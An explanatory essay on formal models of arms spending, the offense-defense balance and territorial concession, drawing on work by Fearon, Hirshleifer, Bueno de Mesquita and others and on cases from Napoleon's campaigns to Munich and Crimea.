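Spending is low at both ends of the table. When defense has a very large advantage, a small force is enough to deter an attack. When offense has the advantage by a similar margin, the states can't deter each other and they fight, but neither gains much by bringing a larger army. Spending more than doubles just above m = 1, where the purpose of arming changes from deterrence to winning a war.

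The percentages for peace and war are not directly comparable, because the winner of a war never has to buy arms again. At a discount factor of 0.5, paying 5% in every period is equivalent to paying 10% once. By that measure, arms cost more at m = 10 than at m = 0.5, and least at m = 100.

Spending peaks at m = 1 only when the two states have equal stakes. Each side's spending equals its own stakes multiplied by both sides' chances of winning, so the side with more at stake buys proportionally more arms. For given stakes, spending is highest when the resulting odds are even. If the defender has three times as much at stake as the attacker, the peak is at m = 3. A moderate offensive advantage can therefore raise spending when the defender has much more at stake. The defender always spends something in these cases, though it would spend nothing if the attacker already had more arms than the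 formula gives.

Bressler and colleagues also let the cost of war depend on m. They divide a war into operations, each with a probability of 1 ÷ (m + 1) of ending in a stalemate, in which case the war continues. The expected number of operations is 11 at m = 0.1, 2 at m = 1 and 1.1 at m = 10. Wars are therefore shorter and cost less when m is higher, which makes victory more valuable and gives both sides a reason to arm slightly more. If each operation costs 0.05 per period, so that a war at parity still costs 0.1, arms spending peaks at about m = 1.09 instead of m = 1, and spending at m = 10 is 18% instead of 17%.

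### When winning is worth almost anything

A state cannot spend more than it has. At m = 1 the formula gives φ ÷ 4, so once φ reaches 4, both sides spend their whole income on the war. More generally, they spend everything when mφ ÷ (1 + m)² is at least 1, which means when

φ ≥ (1 + m)² ÷ m

If φ is 20, both states spend all they can on war for every offense-defense balance m between about 1/18 and 18, so a change in m from 2 to 10 has no effect on their spending. Spending falls to 38% of income when m is 50 and to 20% when m is 100.

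For wars in which both sides attack at once, Bressler and colleagues give a different condition, φ ≥ 2(m + 1), which does not follow from the paper's own premises. The gain from an extra unit of arms is the average of the attacker's gain and the defender's gain. When both sides have spent everything, these gains are equal, at m ÷ (1 + m)², so the condition should be the same as before. With φ = 20, the paper's condition would end full spending at m = 9, even though the spending formula gives 1.8 times a state's income at that point. The mistake makes spending in high-stakes wars appear to fall much sooner than it does, but it does not change the shape of the curve.

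Stakes of 20 are plausible. The same example produces them if the discount factor is just under 0.92 instead of 0.5. If a period is a year, this means valuing next year's income about 8% less than this year's, while a factor of 0.5 would make sense only if a period lasted about eight years. Peace is also harder to keep at these stakes, and fails once m is above about 0.37. From there until m is about 18, the states spend everything they have on war. As the discount factor approaches 1, φ grows without limit, and war spending no longer falls at any m.

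Much of φ comes from the assumption that the loser disappears. In a war over a border province, the loser keeps its own income, so the stakes are much smaller and spending starts to fall as soon as m moves away from 1. The result therefore applies better to limited contests than to wars of national survival, in which governments may spend all they can unless one side's advantage is enormous.

### Build up, or fight at the outset

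In this model, states choose their arms afresh in each period. *Arming and Arms Races*, a draft paper by Fearon (2011), instead lets arms accumulate. In each period two states decide whether to build one more unit, and then whether to attack. Once built, a unit lasts forever and costs nothing to maintain.

In the first version, an attacker wins for certain if it has at least some multiple of the defender's arms, and loses otherwise. The states keep building until neither could reach that multiple by adding one unit while the other adds none.

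| Arms an attacker needs | Equivalent m | Units each state builds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the defender's | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 times | 0.67 | 3 |
| 1.1 times | 0.91 | 11 |

For example, if each state has two units and needs a lead of 2 to 1, a state that secretly built a third would have a lead of only 3 to 2, which is too small. As the required multiple approaches 1, the race never ends. So arms increase with m up to parity, as in the classical argument.

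This version does not go beyond parity. In a second version, Fearon found that states give up on the race if a safe level of arms is too far away, because they would rather fight at the outset than pay to get there. The odds of winning in this version equal the ratio of the two sides' arms, raised to a power n. A state with twice as many arms as its opponent wins 67% of the time when n is 1, and 80% when n is 2.

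In his example, each state has an income of 1 per period, a unit of arms costs 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and victory adds 0.8 to the winner's income. When n is 1, the first stable level is three units each. Reaching it is worth an average of 0.865 per period, slightly more than the 0.860 from fighting right away, so the states build all three units. When n is 2, the first stable level is six units each, which lowers the value of reaching it to 0.77, so the states build only one unit each and go to war.

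Earlier purchases can reverse that choice. If the states in the second case already have four or five units each, they build up to six and remain at peace, because they have already paid most of the cost. This result assumes that upkeep is free. Fearon noted that if arms are expensive enough to maintain, no level of arms is stable, and a war that would end the expense becomes attractive again.

Fearon called a higher n an offensive advantage, but unlike a higher m, it doesn't benefit the side that strikes first. It makes a lead in arms count for more, which raises the value of an additional gun, whereas moving m away from 1 lowers that value. In a war between equals at m = 1, each side would spend twice as much at n = 2 as at n = 1. A new weapon can raise both n and m. If it mainly rewards the side that has more of it, war spending will rise. If it mainly rewards the side that attacks first,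 spending will fall once offense is ahead. The claim that spending falls under extreme offensive advantage applies only to the second kind of weapon.

Fearon also considered a race between a greedy state, which wants territory, and a peaceful one, which only wants to be left alone. Each state's best choice depends on what the other will do. The peaceful state should build if the greedy one is going to, but the greedy one gains nothing by building if the peaceful state will match it. In five numerical examples, the race ended at least 97% of the time with the peaceful state building one unit and the greedy state none. War broke out in 0.2% to 1.5% of cases.

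### Napoleon in Austria, Prussia and Russia

Bressler and colleagues test their spending claim on Napoleon's campaigns. Attack was easy in central Europe, which had farmland to feed his troops, good roads, and enemy capitals that were fairly close. Russia was hard to attack because it had none of these advantages and its armies had room to retreat.

| Campaign | Napoleon's army | What followed |
|---|---|---|
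| Austria, 1805 | 210,000 | He occupied Vienna in just over two months. |
| Prussia, 1806 | 160,000 | He took Berlin 19 days after invading. |
| Russia, 1812 | 685,000 | He took Moscow but lost most of his army. |

Napoleon attacked Austria with the army he had assembled at Boulogne to invade Britain, and Prussia with the troops still east of the Rhine after the Austrian war. Both times he attacked at once instead of waiting to collect more men. To invade Russia, he spent the first half of 1812 gathering supplies and building up the largest army Europe had ever seen, more than three times the size of any he had commanded before. His army initially faced 190,000 Russians.

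Napoleon's own words suggest that he changed his method because of the terrain. He told his stepson Eugène that war in Poland "in no way resembles war in Austria" and that everything was useless without transport. He also prepared for a long campaign, planning to stop at Smolensk, spend the winter in Vilnius and continue in 1813. When the Russians kept retreating, he went on to Moscow instead. Disease, exhaustion, hunger and cold did much of the damage to his army.

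This is good evidence that numbers matter less to a commander who expects to win by moving first, but weaker evidence for the spending formula. Suppose the stakes were the same in all three wars and army size is a fair measure of spending. Then even if m was 1 in Russia, the value at which spending peaks, it would have to be about 11 against Austria and 15 against Prussia. An m of 11 means that Austria would have needed eleven times Napoleon's forces for an even chance of stopping him, which is hard to believe. Something else must explain much of the difference in army size. By 1812 Napoleon had defeated both countries and could draw soldiers from far more of Europe, and he had chosen the size of his 1805 army for a different enemy.

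The comparison also depends on how strong Russia's defensive advantage was. The formula gives the same spending at m and 1/m, so a large army in Russia fits the model only if attack and defense there were fairly evenly matched. If Russia's distances and poor farmland gave defense a very large advantage, the model implies that a modest Russian army should have deterred Napoleon from invading. He may have misjudged the balance, since he hoped that the Russians would fight a decisive battle near the border. If so, the size of his army reflects the m he expected rather than the actual m, which shaped the result of the campaign.

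## When does a defender concede territory instead of fighting for it?

Conceding territory means spending nothing to hold it, and low returns to arming are not enough to make a defender do that. Under the ratio formula, the defender still buys some arms at m = 100, even though it has only a 1% chance of winning.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that under this formula one-sided surrender is never an equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither side wants to change. If the defender has no arms, the attacker can win with a single rifle, so it has no reason to buy a second. But a defender with a few rifles has an excellent chance against a single rifle, so it does better to buy some. Hirshleifer considered this result a crucial flaw in the formula, because countries do sometimes surrender.

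Falling back also differs from conceding. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, whom Bressler and colleagues cite, argued that the best defenses usually have depth, meaning that the defender may give ground but keeps forces in reserve for a counterattack.

### The cost of showing up

A fixed cost of defending is the simplest reason to leave. Under the ratio formula, fighting is worth the stakes times the defender's chance of winning, minus what it spends on arms:

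φ ÷ (1 + m) − mφ ÷ (1 + m)² = φ ÷ (1 + m)²

This is a quarter of the stakes at m = 1, a twenty-fifth at m = 4 and less than a hundredth at m = 10. It never reaches zero, so the defender always fights if guns are its only cost. But if it also has to build and staff a base, at a cost that doesn't depend on the number of guns, it leaves whenever the base costs more than φ ÷ (1 + m)². If the stakes are 2.1 periods of income, as before, and the base costs 0.05 periods, the defender leaves when m exceeds about 5.5.

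Higher stakes raise that threshold slowly. When the stakes are four times as large, the defender concedes once m reaches about 12. An attacker facing the same entry cost does not attack when m is below about 0.18, which is 1 ÷ 5.5.

These figures assume that the attacker can see whether the defender has stayed before buying its own arms. If it can't, an attacker that was sure the defender would leave would be tempted to send almost nothing, which would give the defender a good reason to stay. The defender can therefore leave only some of the time.

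### If the larger force always wins

Even without an entry cost, a defender may concede if a small lead in arms decides the outcome. In the extreme case, the attacker wins if m times its arms exceeds the defender's arms, and loses otherwise. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because both sides pay for their arms but only the winner gets the prize.

Neither side can settle on a fixed amount of force. If the attacker knew how much the defender had, it would buy just enough to win, or none at all. So each side has to be unpredictable, and the model gives the probability of each choice.

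Take m above 1, with the ground worth φ to both sides. The defender never spends more than φ, so an attacker that spends φ ÷ m can be sure of winning, which leaves it with φ − φ ÷ m. An attacker that varies its force must do equally well with every size it uses, including sizes close to zero. But a force close to zero wins only if the defender has spent nothing. The defender must therefore spend nothing with probability

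(φ − φ ÷ m) ÷ φ = 1 − 1 ÷ m

The defender must also do equally well no matter what amount it spends between 0 and φ, so the attacker must spread its spending evenly between 0 and φ ÷ m, which averages φ ÷ 2m. The defender spends φ ÷ 2 on average when it fights. It fights with probability 1 ÷ m, so its overall average is also φ ÷ 2m.

| m | How often the defender concedes | Each side's average spending, as a share of the stakes | The same under the ratio formula |
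|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 22% |
| 4 | 75% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 8% |

Spending again peaks at m = 1, but the peak is higher and spending falls more steeply from it. A defender that fights wins half the time, however large m is. Counting the times it concedes, the defender holds the ground with probability 1/(2m), so on average the ground it holds is worth as much as it spends.

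When m is below 1, the attacker rather than the defender sometimes declines to fight. The probability that it does not attack is 1 − m, or 75% at m = 1/4. Each side spends mφ ÷ 2 on average.

If the two sides value the ground differently, the defender concedes with probability

1 − defender's stakes ÷ (m × attacker's stakes)

or never, if this is negative. At m = 4, a defender with four times as much at stake as the attacker always fights.

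Most contests lie somewhere between the ratio formula and the all-pay auction. To describe them, one can raise the ratio of effective forces to a power, as Fearon did in his arms race model. Call the power r. At r = 1 this is the ordinary ratio formula, and as r grows, it approaches the all-pay auction. If both sides choose fixed amounts, they still buy equal quantities of arms, and fighting is worth

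φ × (1 − (r − 1) × mʳ) ÷ (1 + mʳ)²

to the defender. This becomes negative when mʳ exceeds 1 ÷ (r − 1), and from then on the defender sometimes stays out. If r is 1 or less, that never happens. It happens at an m of about 3.8 when r is 1.2, at about 1.6 when r is 1.5, and at 1 when r is 2.

When m is above the threshold and r is at most 2, the defender fights with probability equal to the threshold divided by m. For example, with r = 1.5 and m = 4, it fights 40% of the time and concedes 60%. At r = 2 it concedes exactly as often as in the all-pay auction, so a defender can concede frequently even when a lead in arms isn't fully decisive.

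It is uncertain how decisive a lead is in real wars. *Managing asymmetric conflict* (Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues, 2005) cites Rotte and Schmidt's study of a large sample of battles, which found that relative force size predicts victory poorly. This finding may count less against the all-pay auction than it seems to, because the study could only include battles that took place. If badly outmatched defenders tend to concede, the remaining battles are the closer ones. Raw numbers also leave out everything that m includes.

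### Scaring a rival off

*Factional Conflict and Territorial Rents* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2016) applies the all-pay auction to armed groups that fight over places where they can make money. One case that motivated the paper was the Mexican state of Michoacán, where Los Zetas tried in 2009 to take smuggling routes from another drug organization, La Familia. Drug-related killings there more than tripled, to an average of 67 a month.

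In his model, factions hold territories around a circle and sell the same good. One territory becomes vulnerable, and its holder and the neighboring factions decide how much to invest in fighting for it. What matters to each faction is its incremental return, the difference in its later income between winning and losing. With two factions, the one with the lower return cedes the territory with probability

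(higher return − lower return) ÷ higher return

Bueno de Mesquita calls this effect "scare-off." If the returns are 4 and 1, the weaker faction cedes 75% of the time. If the higher return rises to 8, the weaker faction cedes 87.5% of the time, because the stronger faction is willing to invest more and its rival has less reason to resist. The formula is the same as before, with m times the attacker's stakes as the higher return and the defender's stakes as the lower one.

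He counts violence only when both sides invest, and its expected amount is the square of the lower return, divided by the higher return. With returns of 4 and 1, that is 0.25. Doubling the higher return halves the expected violence, while doubling the lower one quadruples it, because the weaker faction fights more often and invests more when it does. So a territory may be quiet because one faction is too strong to resist, and violence may rise because the weaker one has become more willing to fight.

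Adding a third contender makes the faction with the lowest return certain to cede. In the cases that Bueno de Mesquita studied, that faction was the defender, and the two attackers were left to fight over its territory. He derived these results from theory and did not test how often real gangs or cartels cede ground.

### Surrender that leaves something

In the all-pay auction, a lone defender facing one attacker concedes only some of the time. Hirshleifer found that the defender can concede with certainty if the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts. Under this formula, a side with no arms still keeps some of the prize. He thought this was realistic because even an unopposed victor has to find the spoils and carry them off, and because real battlefields have refuges.

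In his numerical example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66. The second spends nothing but still keeps 6.7% of the prize, worth 6.7 to it. To get even odds, it would also have to spend 66, for an expected gain of only 50. The same example applies when both sides value the prize at 100 and offense has a fourfold advantage. The defender again spends nothing, and the attacker needs to spend only about 16.5, a quarter as much as the first side did in the original case.

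With equal stakes of 100 and m = 1, neither side arms in this example, because the first gun is worth no more than it costs. Arms spending therefore does not always peak at parity. Here it jumps from zero once m is clearly above 1, then falls. The attacker spends 22 at m = 2 and 9 at m = 10.

Hirshleifer did not work out what happens when neither peace nor surrender is stable. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, completed the analysis and found four possible outcomes.

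| Outcome | When it occurs | What the two sides do |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | Neither side has much at stake | Neither arms. |
| Submission | One side has much more at stake, or is much more effective | The stronger side arms and the weaker side spends nothing. |
| Insurgency | The stronger side's lead is smaller | The stronger side keeps a fixed force. The weaker side usually does nothing, but sometimes strikes with a larger force. |
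| War | Both have a lot at stake and neither has a large lead | Both vary their forces unpredictably. |

A gain in one side's fighting ability works like a rise in its stakes, so it can turn either peace or war into submission. Ewerhart gives two possible examples: the Spanish and Portuguese conquest of the Americas, where peace turned into submission, and Japan's surrender after the atomic bombs, where war did. He uses these cases as illustrations and did not estimate the model for either.

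Insurgency is a partial concession. If the stronger side values the prize more, the weaker side strikes less often, but its strikes are as large as before. Ewerhart also showed that as chance matters less, each side's expected gain approaches its value in the all-pay auction.

### When the defender has to commit first

So far the two sides have usually chosen their forces at the same time. But a defender often has to build its walls first, so the attacker can see them before deciding what to do.

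Suppose again that the larger effective force always wins. To beat a defender with D units of arms, the attacker has to spend just over D ÷ m, which is worthwhile if the ground is worth more than that to the attacker. The defender can therefore deter the attack by buying arms worth m times the ground's value to the attacker. If both sides value the ground at 100, deterrence costs 50 at m = 0.5, which the defender would pay, and 400 at m = 4, which it would not. When stakes are equal, the defender deters the attack whenever m is below 1 and concedes for certain whenever m is above 1. If the defender has three times as much at stake as the attacker, it deters the attack until m reaches 3.

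Under the ratio formula, a defender that commits first does not surrender. Deterrence still costs the same, but the defender can spend less by buying some arms and accepting the risk of attack. With stakes of 100 and m = 4, it spends 6.25 and holds the ground one time in eight. It does best to deter the attack when m is at most 0.5 and to arm lightly when m is higher. A defender concedes only if a partial defense is worth less than it costs.

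Defenders can concede ground in computer security. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Ebel and Mitra modeled a defender that first pays to make its system harder to break into. The attacker then decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success, and the attacker needs only one success.

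As the defender spends more, the attacker at first makes more attempts to compensate, then fewer, and eventually none. Ebel and Mitra call the defensive spending needed to stop all attempts the "Price of Deterrence." If the attacker would gain $100,000 from a break-in and each attempt costs $10,000, it stops trying once an attempt has less than about a 9.5% chance of success.

The defender in this example would also lose $100,000 from a break-in. Its best choice depends on how vulnerable the system is before the defender spends anything.

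| Initial chance that an attempt succeeds | Cost of full deterrence | Expected loss with no spending | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $24,000 | $86,000 | Deter |
| 79% | $90,000 | $94,000 | Deter |
| 81% | $102,000 | $94,000 | Spend nothing |

When initial vulnerability rises past about 80%, the defender's best choice jumps from spending almost as much as it could lose to spending nothing. It has no reason to spend an amount in between, because a partial defense attracts more attempts. The attacker makes the equivalent of 1.7 attempts when each has an 80% chance of breaching the system, but 3.7 when each has a 24% chance.

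This sudden jump depends on how quickly security spending reduces vulnerability. Ebel and Mitra found that a moderate investment is sometimes best under another standard formula for that relationship. They also assumed that both sides know each other's costs and gains. A defender that is uncertain about these may spend far too much, or give up a system it could have protected.

Dunne and colleagues studied a defender that can't change its methods in time. In their model, a dominant side such as a government chooses its forces, and its challengers then choose a way of fighting that those forces are not prepared for. This gives the challengers an extra advantage whenever they attack. Dunne and colleagues cite the September 11 commission's estimate that the attacks cost al-Qaeda less than $500,000.

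When challengers can adapt like this, the defender may be unable to deter them however much it spends. Even if it could, it may do better to spend less and fight off attacks when they come. Because its spending buys less security, the defender settles for less security. In Dunne and colleagues' model, a defender can therefore give up on deterrence without giving up territory.

### When fighting destroys the prize

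War usually damages what the two sides are fighting over, so a defender may save part of it by conceding. Suppose that fighting destroys half the value of a city. Under the ratio formula, fighting is then worth half of φ ÷ (1 + m)² to the defender, or 12.5% of the city's original value at m = 1, 2% at m = 4 and 0.4% at m = 10. The defender should surrender if it can keep more than that by doing so. At m = 10, the attacker would only have to leave it slightly more than 0.4% of the city's original value.

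The Mongols' threats persuaded people to surrender only if they expected to be spared. The defenders at Ain Jalut did not expect mercy, so they had nothing to gain by conceding.

Destruction can also discourage the attacker. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, studied all-pay auctions in which the two sides' efforts change the value of the prize. As in ordinary all-pay auctions, at most one side stays out with positive probability. That side is not always the one that looks weaker, and a side with higher costs and a lower valuation of the prize sometimes does better than its opponent.

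For example, suppose m is 2 and an attacker wants a city for its factories. Each unit of arms the attacker uses destroys two units of the factories' value to it, while damage doesn't change the city's value to the defender. The defender would concede half the time if there were no destruction, but with it the defender always fights, and the attacker chooses not to attack a third of the time. The attacker's weapons are still more effective than the defender's, but using many of them would destroy too much of the factories' value.

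### Choosing which sites to leave undefended

A defender with several sites has another reason to leave some of them undefended, because protecting one makes the others more attractive to an attacker. Dunne and colleagues give the example of the Irish Republican Army, which switched from military targets in Northern Ireland to civilian targets in Britain, and then to expensive commercial targets in the City of London, as British counter-terrorism efforts grew.

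Suppose a defender has six units of arms to divide among three sites, worth 10, 6 and 2 to both sides. The attacker has one unit. It sees how the defender has divided its arms and attacks the site with the highest expected gain, which is the site's value times the chance of success under the ratio formula. The defender wants to make that gain as small as possible, so it should reinforce the most attractive site until the next one is equally attractive, then reinforce both, and continue this way until its arms run out.

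| m | Arms at the site worth 10 | Arms at the site worth 6 | Arms at the site worth 2 | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 1.25 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |

The defender leaves a site undefended when attacking it would be worth no more to the attacker than attacking the defended sites. As m rises, the defended sites become easier to take, so the defender moves its arms to the most valuable sites. At m = 10 it protects only one site, without having cut its spending. It concedes the other two because its arms do more good at the site it protects.

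This reasoning works only if the defender can lose one site and keep the rest. If losing any gate means losing the whole city, guarding four gates and leaving the fifth open is pointless, so the defender must defend every gate or give up the city. Each additional gate makes giving up more attractive, because it gives the attacker another chance to get in. If each of five gates holds 90% of the time, an attacker that tries all five gets in 41% of the time.

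In other contests the prize depends only on how many battles each side wins. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) finds when two sides with different costs will each settle on a fixed effort in such a contest. They always do so when r is at most 1 for a single battle, 1/2 for three battles and 1/3 for five. Neither side then abandons any battle, as long as every battle can affect the prize, for the same reason that Hirshleifer gave for a single contest. Above these limits, that guarantee no longer holds for every division of the prize and every difference in costs. So a defender may abandon some battles in a contest made up of many, even if a lead in arms is not very decisive in any one of them.

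Whether a defender should concede a territory depends on its position as well as its value. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, only a faction that holds a neighboring territory can attack, so a faction with three territories in a row doesn't need to defend the middle one. The model ends after one fight, so it leaves out the protection that the outer territories would give the middle one in later fights. A faction that expects more fights should count that protection, because ceding an outer territory exposes the middle one.

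## What happens after a defender has conceded territory?

A concession settles a contest only if the side that gains the ground stops there. Land brings taxes, recruits and better positions, so that side may soon be able to demand more. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modeled two states that bargain over land when each concession changes the odds of a later war. He found that the weaker state can lose everything, piece by piece, without fighting.

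### Losing ground in slices

In this model, the attacker sets a new division of the territory in each period, either by demanding land or by seizing it. The defender then accepts the division or goes to war. Both sides suffer losses in a war, and the winner keeps all the territory permanently. The attacker's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous period, because it needs time to turn new land into military strength.

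The defender can either fight at today's odds or give up some land and keep the rest for one more period, after which its odds will be worse. The attacker takes exactly as much as the defender will give up without fighting. Because war is destructive, there is always some slice small enough that the defender will give it up rather than fight, provided that the states can divide the land finely and the odds change smoothly.

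In the simplest case, the attacker's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Then

slice taken in each period = defender's cost of war × (1 − discount factor)²

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a war costs each side as much as the whole territory yields in one period. The attacker then takes 1 × 0.1² = 0.01, or 1% of the territory, each period. If holding more land didn't affect the odds of winning a war, the attacker would take 10% at once and then stop. The defender resists harder because it expects further demands, so it loses ground more slowly at first but keeps losing it.

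The outcome depends on how strongly land affects the odds. The table shows the defender's share of the territory if each side starts with half.

| Period | Land doesn't affect the odds | 1% of land shifts the odds by half a point | By 1 point | By 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| 10 | 40% | 38% | 40% | 43% |
| 20 | 40% | 33% | 30% | 32% |
| 30 | 40% | 31% | 20% | 0 |
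| 50 | 40% | 30% | 0 | 0 |

At half a point, the defender's share levels off at 30% of the land. The defender would still win a war 40% of the time then, so it would rather fight than accept less. At two points, every loss weakens the defender so much that its next loss is larger. In this case, if the defender had begun with more than 60% of the land, the attacker would have had to make the concessions.

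In Fearon's formula, the defender keeps conceding small slices until it has no land left, but the formula doesn't account for the fact that a state that gives up everything avoids the cost of a war. In the one-point case, once the defender holds only 10% of the land, a war would cost it as much as it could expect to win, so it surrenders the rest at once.

Fearon called a strong effect of land on the odds of winning "offense dominance." This effect resembles the power n in his later arms race model, which makes any lead count for more, and is not the same as a high m. By contrast, he noted that an advantage for whichever side attacks narrows the range of divisions that both states would accept, and may leave none.

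### Ground worth a war

The defender may fight if losing the next piece of land would abruptly worsen its odds of winning a war. Fearon's example of such strategic territory is the Golan Heights, and a river or a line of border fortifications could have the same effect.

Suppose an attacker holds 40% of the territory and has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the next piece of land includes heights that would raise that chance to 90%. With the same discount factor and war costs as before, the attacker expects 5 from a war and only 4 from keeping what it has. The defender expects 3 from fighting now. If it gives up the heights, it keeps at most 60% of the territory for one period, and after that a war would be worth nothing to it. Conceding is therefore worth at most 0.6, so the defender fights.

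A permanent division of 55% to 45% would be worth 5.5 to the attacker and 4.5 to the defender, so both would do better than in a war. But the attacker can't commit to stopping there once it holds the heights.

Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, call the danger of strengthening an opponent by making concessions to it "Ethelred's trap," after the English king who gave money to Danish invaders. In one version, the opponent can attack again immediately with its new strength. Suppose it starts with 10% of the territory, its chance of winning is 50% plus 0.4 percentage points for each percent it holds, and each side's losses from a war are worth a tenth of the territory. The opponent would prefer peace only if it held at least two-thirds of the territory, but the defender would rather fight than let it hold more than 64%, so no concession can prevent a war.

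A defender can avoid war by conceding territory gradually. If the opponent needs time to turn each piece of territory into military strength, the defender can hand over the next piece before attacking becomes worthwhile. A large, sudden concession can thus lead to war even if a series of small ones would not.

### The case for and against appeasement

Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, defines appeasement as making unilateral concessions in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict. Whether it works depends partly on what the opponent wants. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, considers a declining state that is unsure of a rising state's aims. The declining state prefers to satisfy those aims if they are limited, but if they are unlimited it prefers to fight early, because it is getting weaker. With each concession it loses some strategic advantage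 but may learn which kind of opponent it faces.

In Fearon's model, the attacker wants all the territory from the start, and its demands grow because its power grows. However, the political scientists Kenneth Schultz and Hein Goemans have argued that states in territorial disputes usually claim a particular, bounded piece of land. If they are right, an attacker would usually stop making demands once it had the land it claimed.

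An opponent with unlimited aims can pretend to have limited ones. In September 1938 Hitler called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe. Czechoslovakia gave up the region, which held its main border fortifications, and within six months German troops occupied Prague without a battle. The Sudetenland's strategic value gave Czechoslovakia a strong reason to fight for it, but the country's odds were already poor because Britain and France had made clear that they would not help.

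Britain may have appeased Hitler mainly to buy time to rearm. Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue this in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008), rejecting the usual view that Britain naively hoped to satisfy him. Buying time can make sense even against an opponent with unlimited aims, but only if the defender gains more from the delay than its opponent. In the year after Munich, Britain built fighters and radar stations, while Germany acquired Czechoslovakia's tanks and arms factories. *When states appease*, by Peter Trubowitz and Peter Harris, argues that Chamberlain also wanted to reduce the German danger while still spending money on his party's priorities at home.

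A state with several opponents may concede to one so it can save its strength for the others. The usual objection is that giving in to one challenger encourages the rest. Treisman showed that fighting can encourage them too, if it exhausts the defender.

Suppose a defender faces two challengers, one after the other. Each contests something worth 3, and each side loses 2 by fighting. A strong defender always wins, but one fight weakens it so much that a second would bring it only 1.5, less than the 2 it would lose by fighting. The second challenger therefore attacks and meets no resistance, so the defender ends up with 3 − 2 = 1 in total. If the defender instead concedes to the first challenger, it stays strong enough to fight the second. The second challenger backs down if it thinks the defender is at least 60% likely to be strong, and the defender then keeps 3.

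Pericles urged the Athenians to leave their farmland to the Spartans, warning that their subject cities would revolt if Athens lost too many soldiers defending it. Machiavelli thought that yielding to a single enemy only invites further demands, but that a state with several enemies may be wise to hand some of its possessions to one of them.

Treisman's argument is strongest when the conceded asset has little military value. His model assumes that the first challenger doesn't grow stronger from what it receives and never comes back for more, which rules out the problem that Fearon studied.

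A concession can also affect what others believe about the defender. *When to Appease and When to Punish*, by Levine and Ohanian, models a small attack that may precede a larger one. Appeasement is a sign of strength in one kind of equilibrium and a sign of weakness in another, but it signals weakness only because deterrence fails there.

### Taking first and leaving the other side to respond

States that gain territory usually seize it without first demanding it, leaving the defender to choose between starting a war and accepting the loss. In *By fait accompli, not coercion*, Altman (2017) counted 112 such successful land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat persuaded a state to hand over territory. Russia, for example, took Crimea without first threatening to attack Ukraine unless it gave up the peninsula. The comparison probably understates the effect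 of threats, because it omits private threats and concessions that states made before anyone threatened them.

Altman later extended the work in a book, *Taking Territory*, which covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to *Dan Altman* (2026), from Dartmouth's Dickey Center, he found that before 1945 states often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas. Since then they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war.

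The small seizures look like Fearon's slices, but their motives are often different. Altman attributes many land grabs to concern for image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers, so an attacker may stop before it reaches the limit of its power. The attacker in Fearon's model always knows how much it can take, but a real one may misjudge what the defender will tolerate. Altman found that such miscalculations set off many of the wars since 1945.

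### When toughness breeds toughness

The risk of miscalculation is greater when either side can move first. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models two states that each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to claim more of a shared territory. If only one does, the other must concede or fight, and the challenger may have an advantage from moving first. If both do, they fight on equal terms. Each state knows its own cost of challenging but not the other's.

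Suppose each state starts with half the territory, values a share x at √x, and would lose 0.1 from a war. The table shows how much a state gains by challenging, before subtracting the cost of the challenge itself.

| A lone challenger's chance of winning | Gain if the other state holds back | Gain if the other state also challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 85% | 0.29 | 0.35 |

In the first row, a state has less reason to challenge if it expects the other to challenge, so toughness makes the other side yield, as in the game of chicken. In the second row, a state that holds back while the other challenges will have to give up almost everything, so it has more reason to challenge if it expects the other to. In this example, the first pattern changes to the second at a chance of about 79%, or an m of about 3.7 when arms are equal.

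A large first-mover advantage has this effect only if war does fairly little harm. If that harm exceeded about 0.21 in the example, toughness would always make the other side yield. The result also requires that losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. If the states see the territory as an indivisible matter of prestige, they are back in a game of chicken, however large the first-mover advantage. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that reassurance can prevent conflict when toughness makes the other side tougher, but that looking weak is dangerous when toughness makes the other side yield.

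A higher cost of war can make conflict more likely, because each state becomes willing to concede more and a challenger therefore stands to gain more. In the symmetric version of the model, the risk of conflict rises with the cost of war until a state would rather give up everything than fight. Beyond that point, further increases in cost make the states more cautious.

Baliga and Sjöström also explain that a successful land grab makes the state that lost territory more likely to make the next challenge, because it has more to win back and less left to lose. In their numerical example with a single period, each state challenges 20% of the time and war breaks out 4% of the time. With a second period that the states care about enough, neither challenges in the first.

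In Baliga and Sjöström's model, losing territory makes the loser more determined but leaves its strength unchanged. This gives the attacker a reason for restraint that is absent from Fearon's model, where the loser becomes weaker. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that seizing land would be more tempting if it also brought military power. A state that loses territory can become both weaker and more determined. France wanted Alsace-Lorraine back after losing it to Germany in 1871, but it did not fight Germany again until 1914, when it had Russia and Britain on its side.

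### Trading space for time

In a large country, a defender that retreats with its army intact may have better odds farther back, because the advancing army stretches its supply lines and has to leave troops behind to guard them. Fearon's assumption that holding more land never lowers a state's chance of winning can therefore be wrong.

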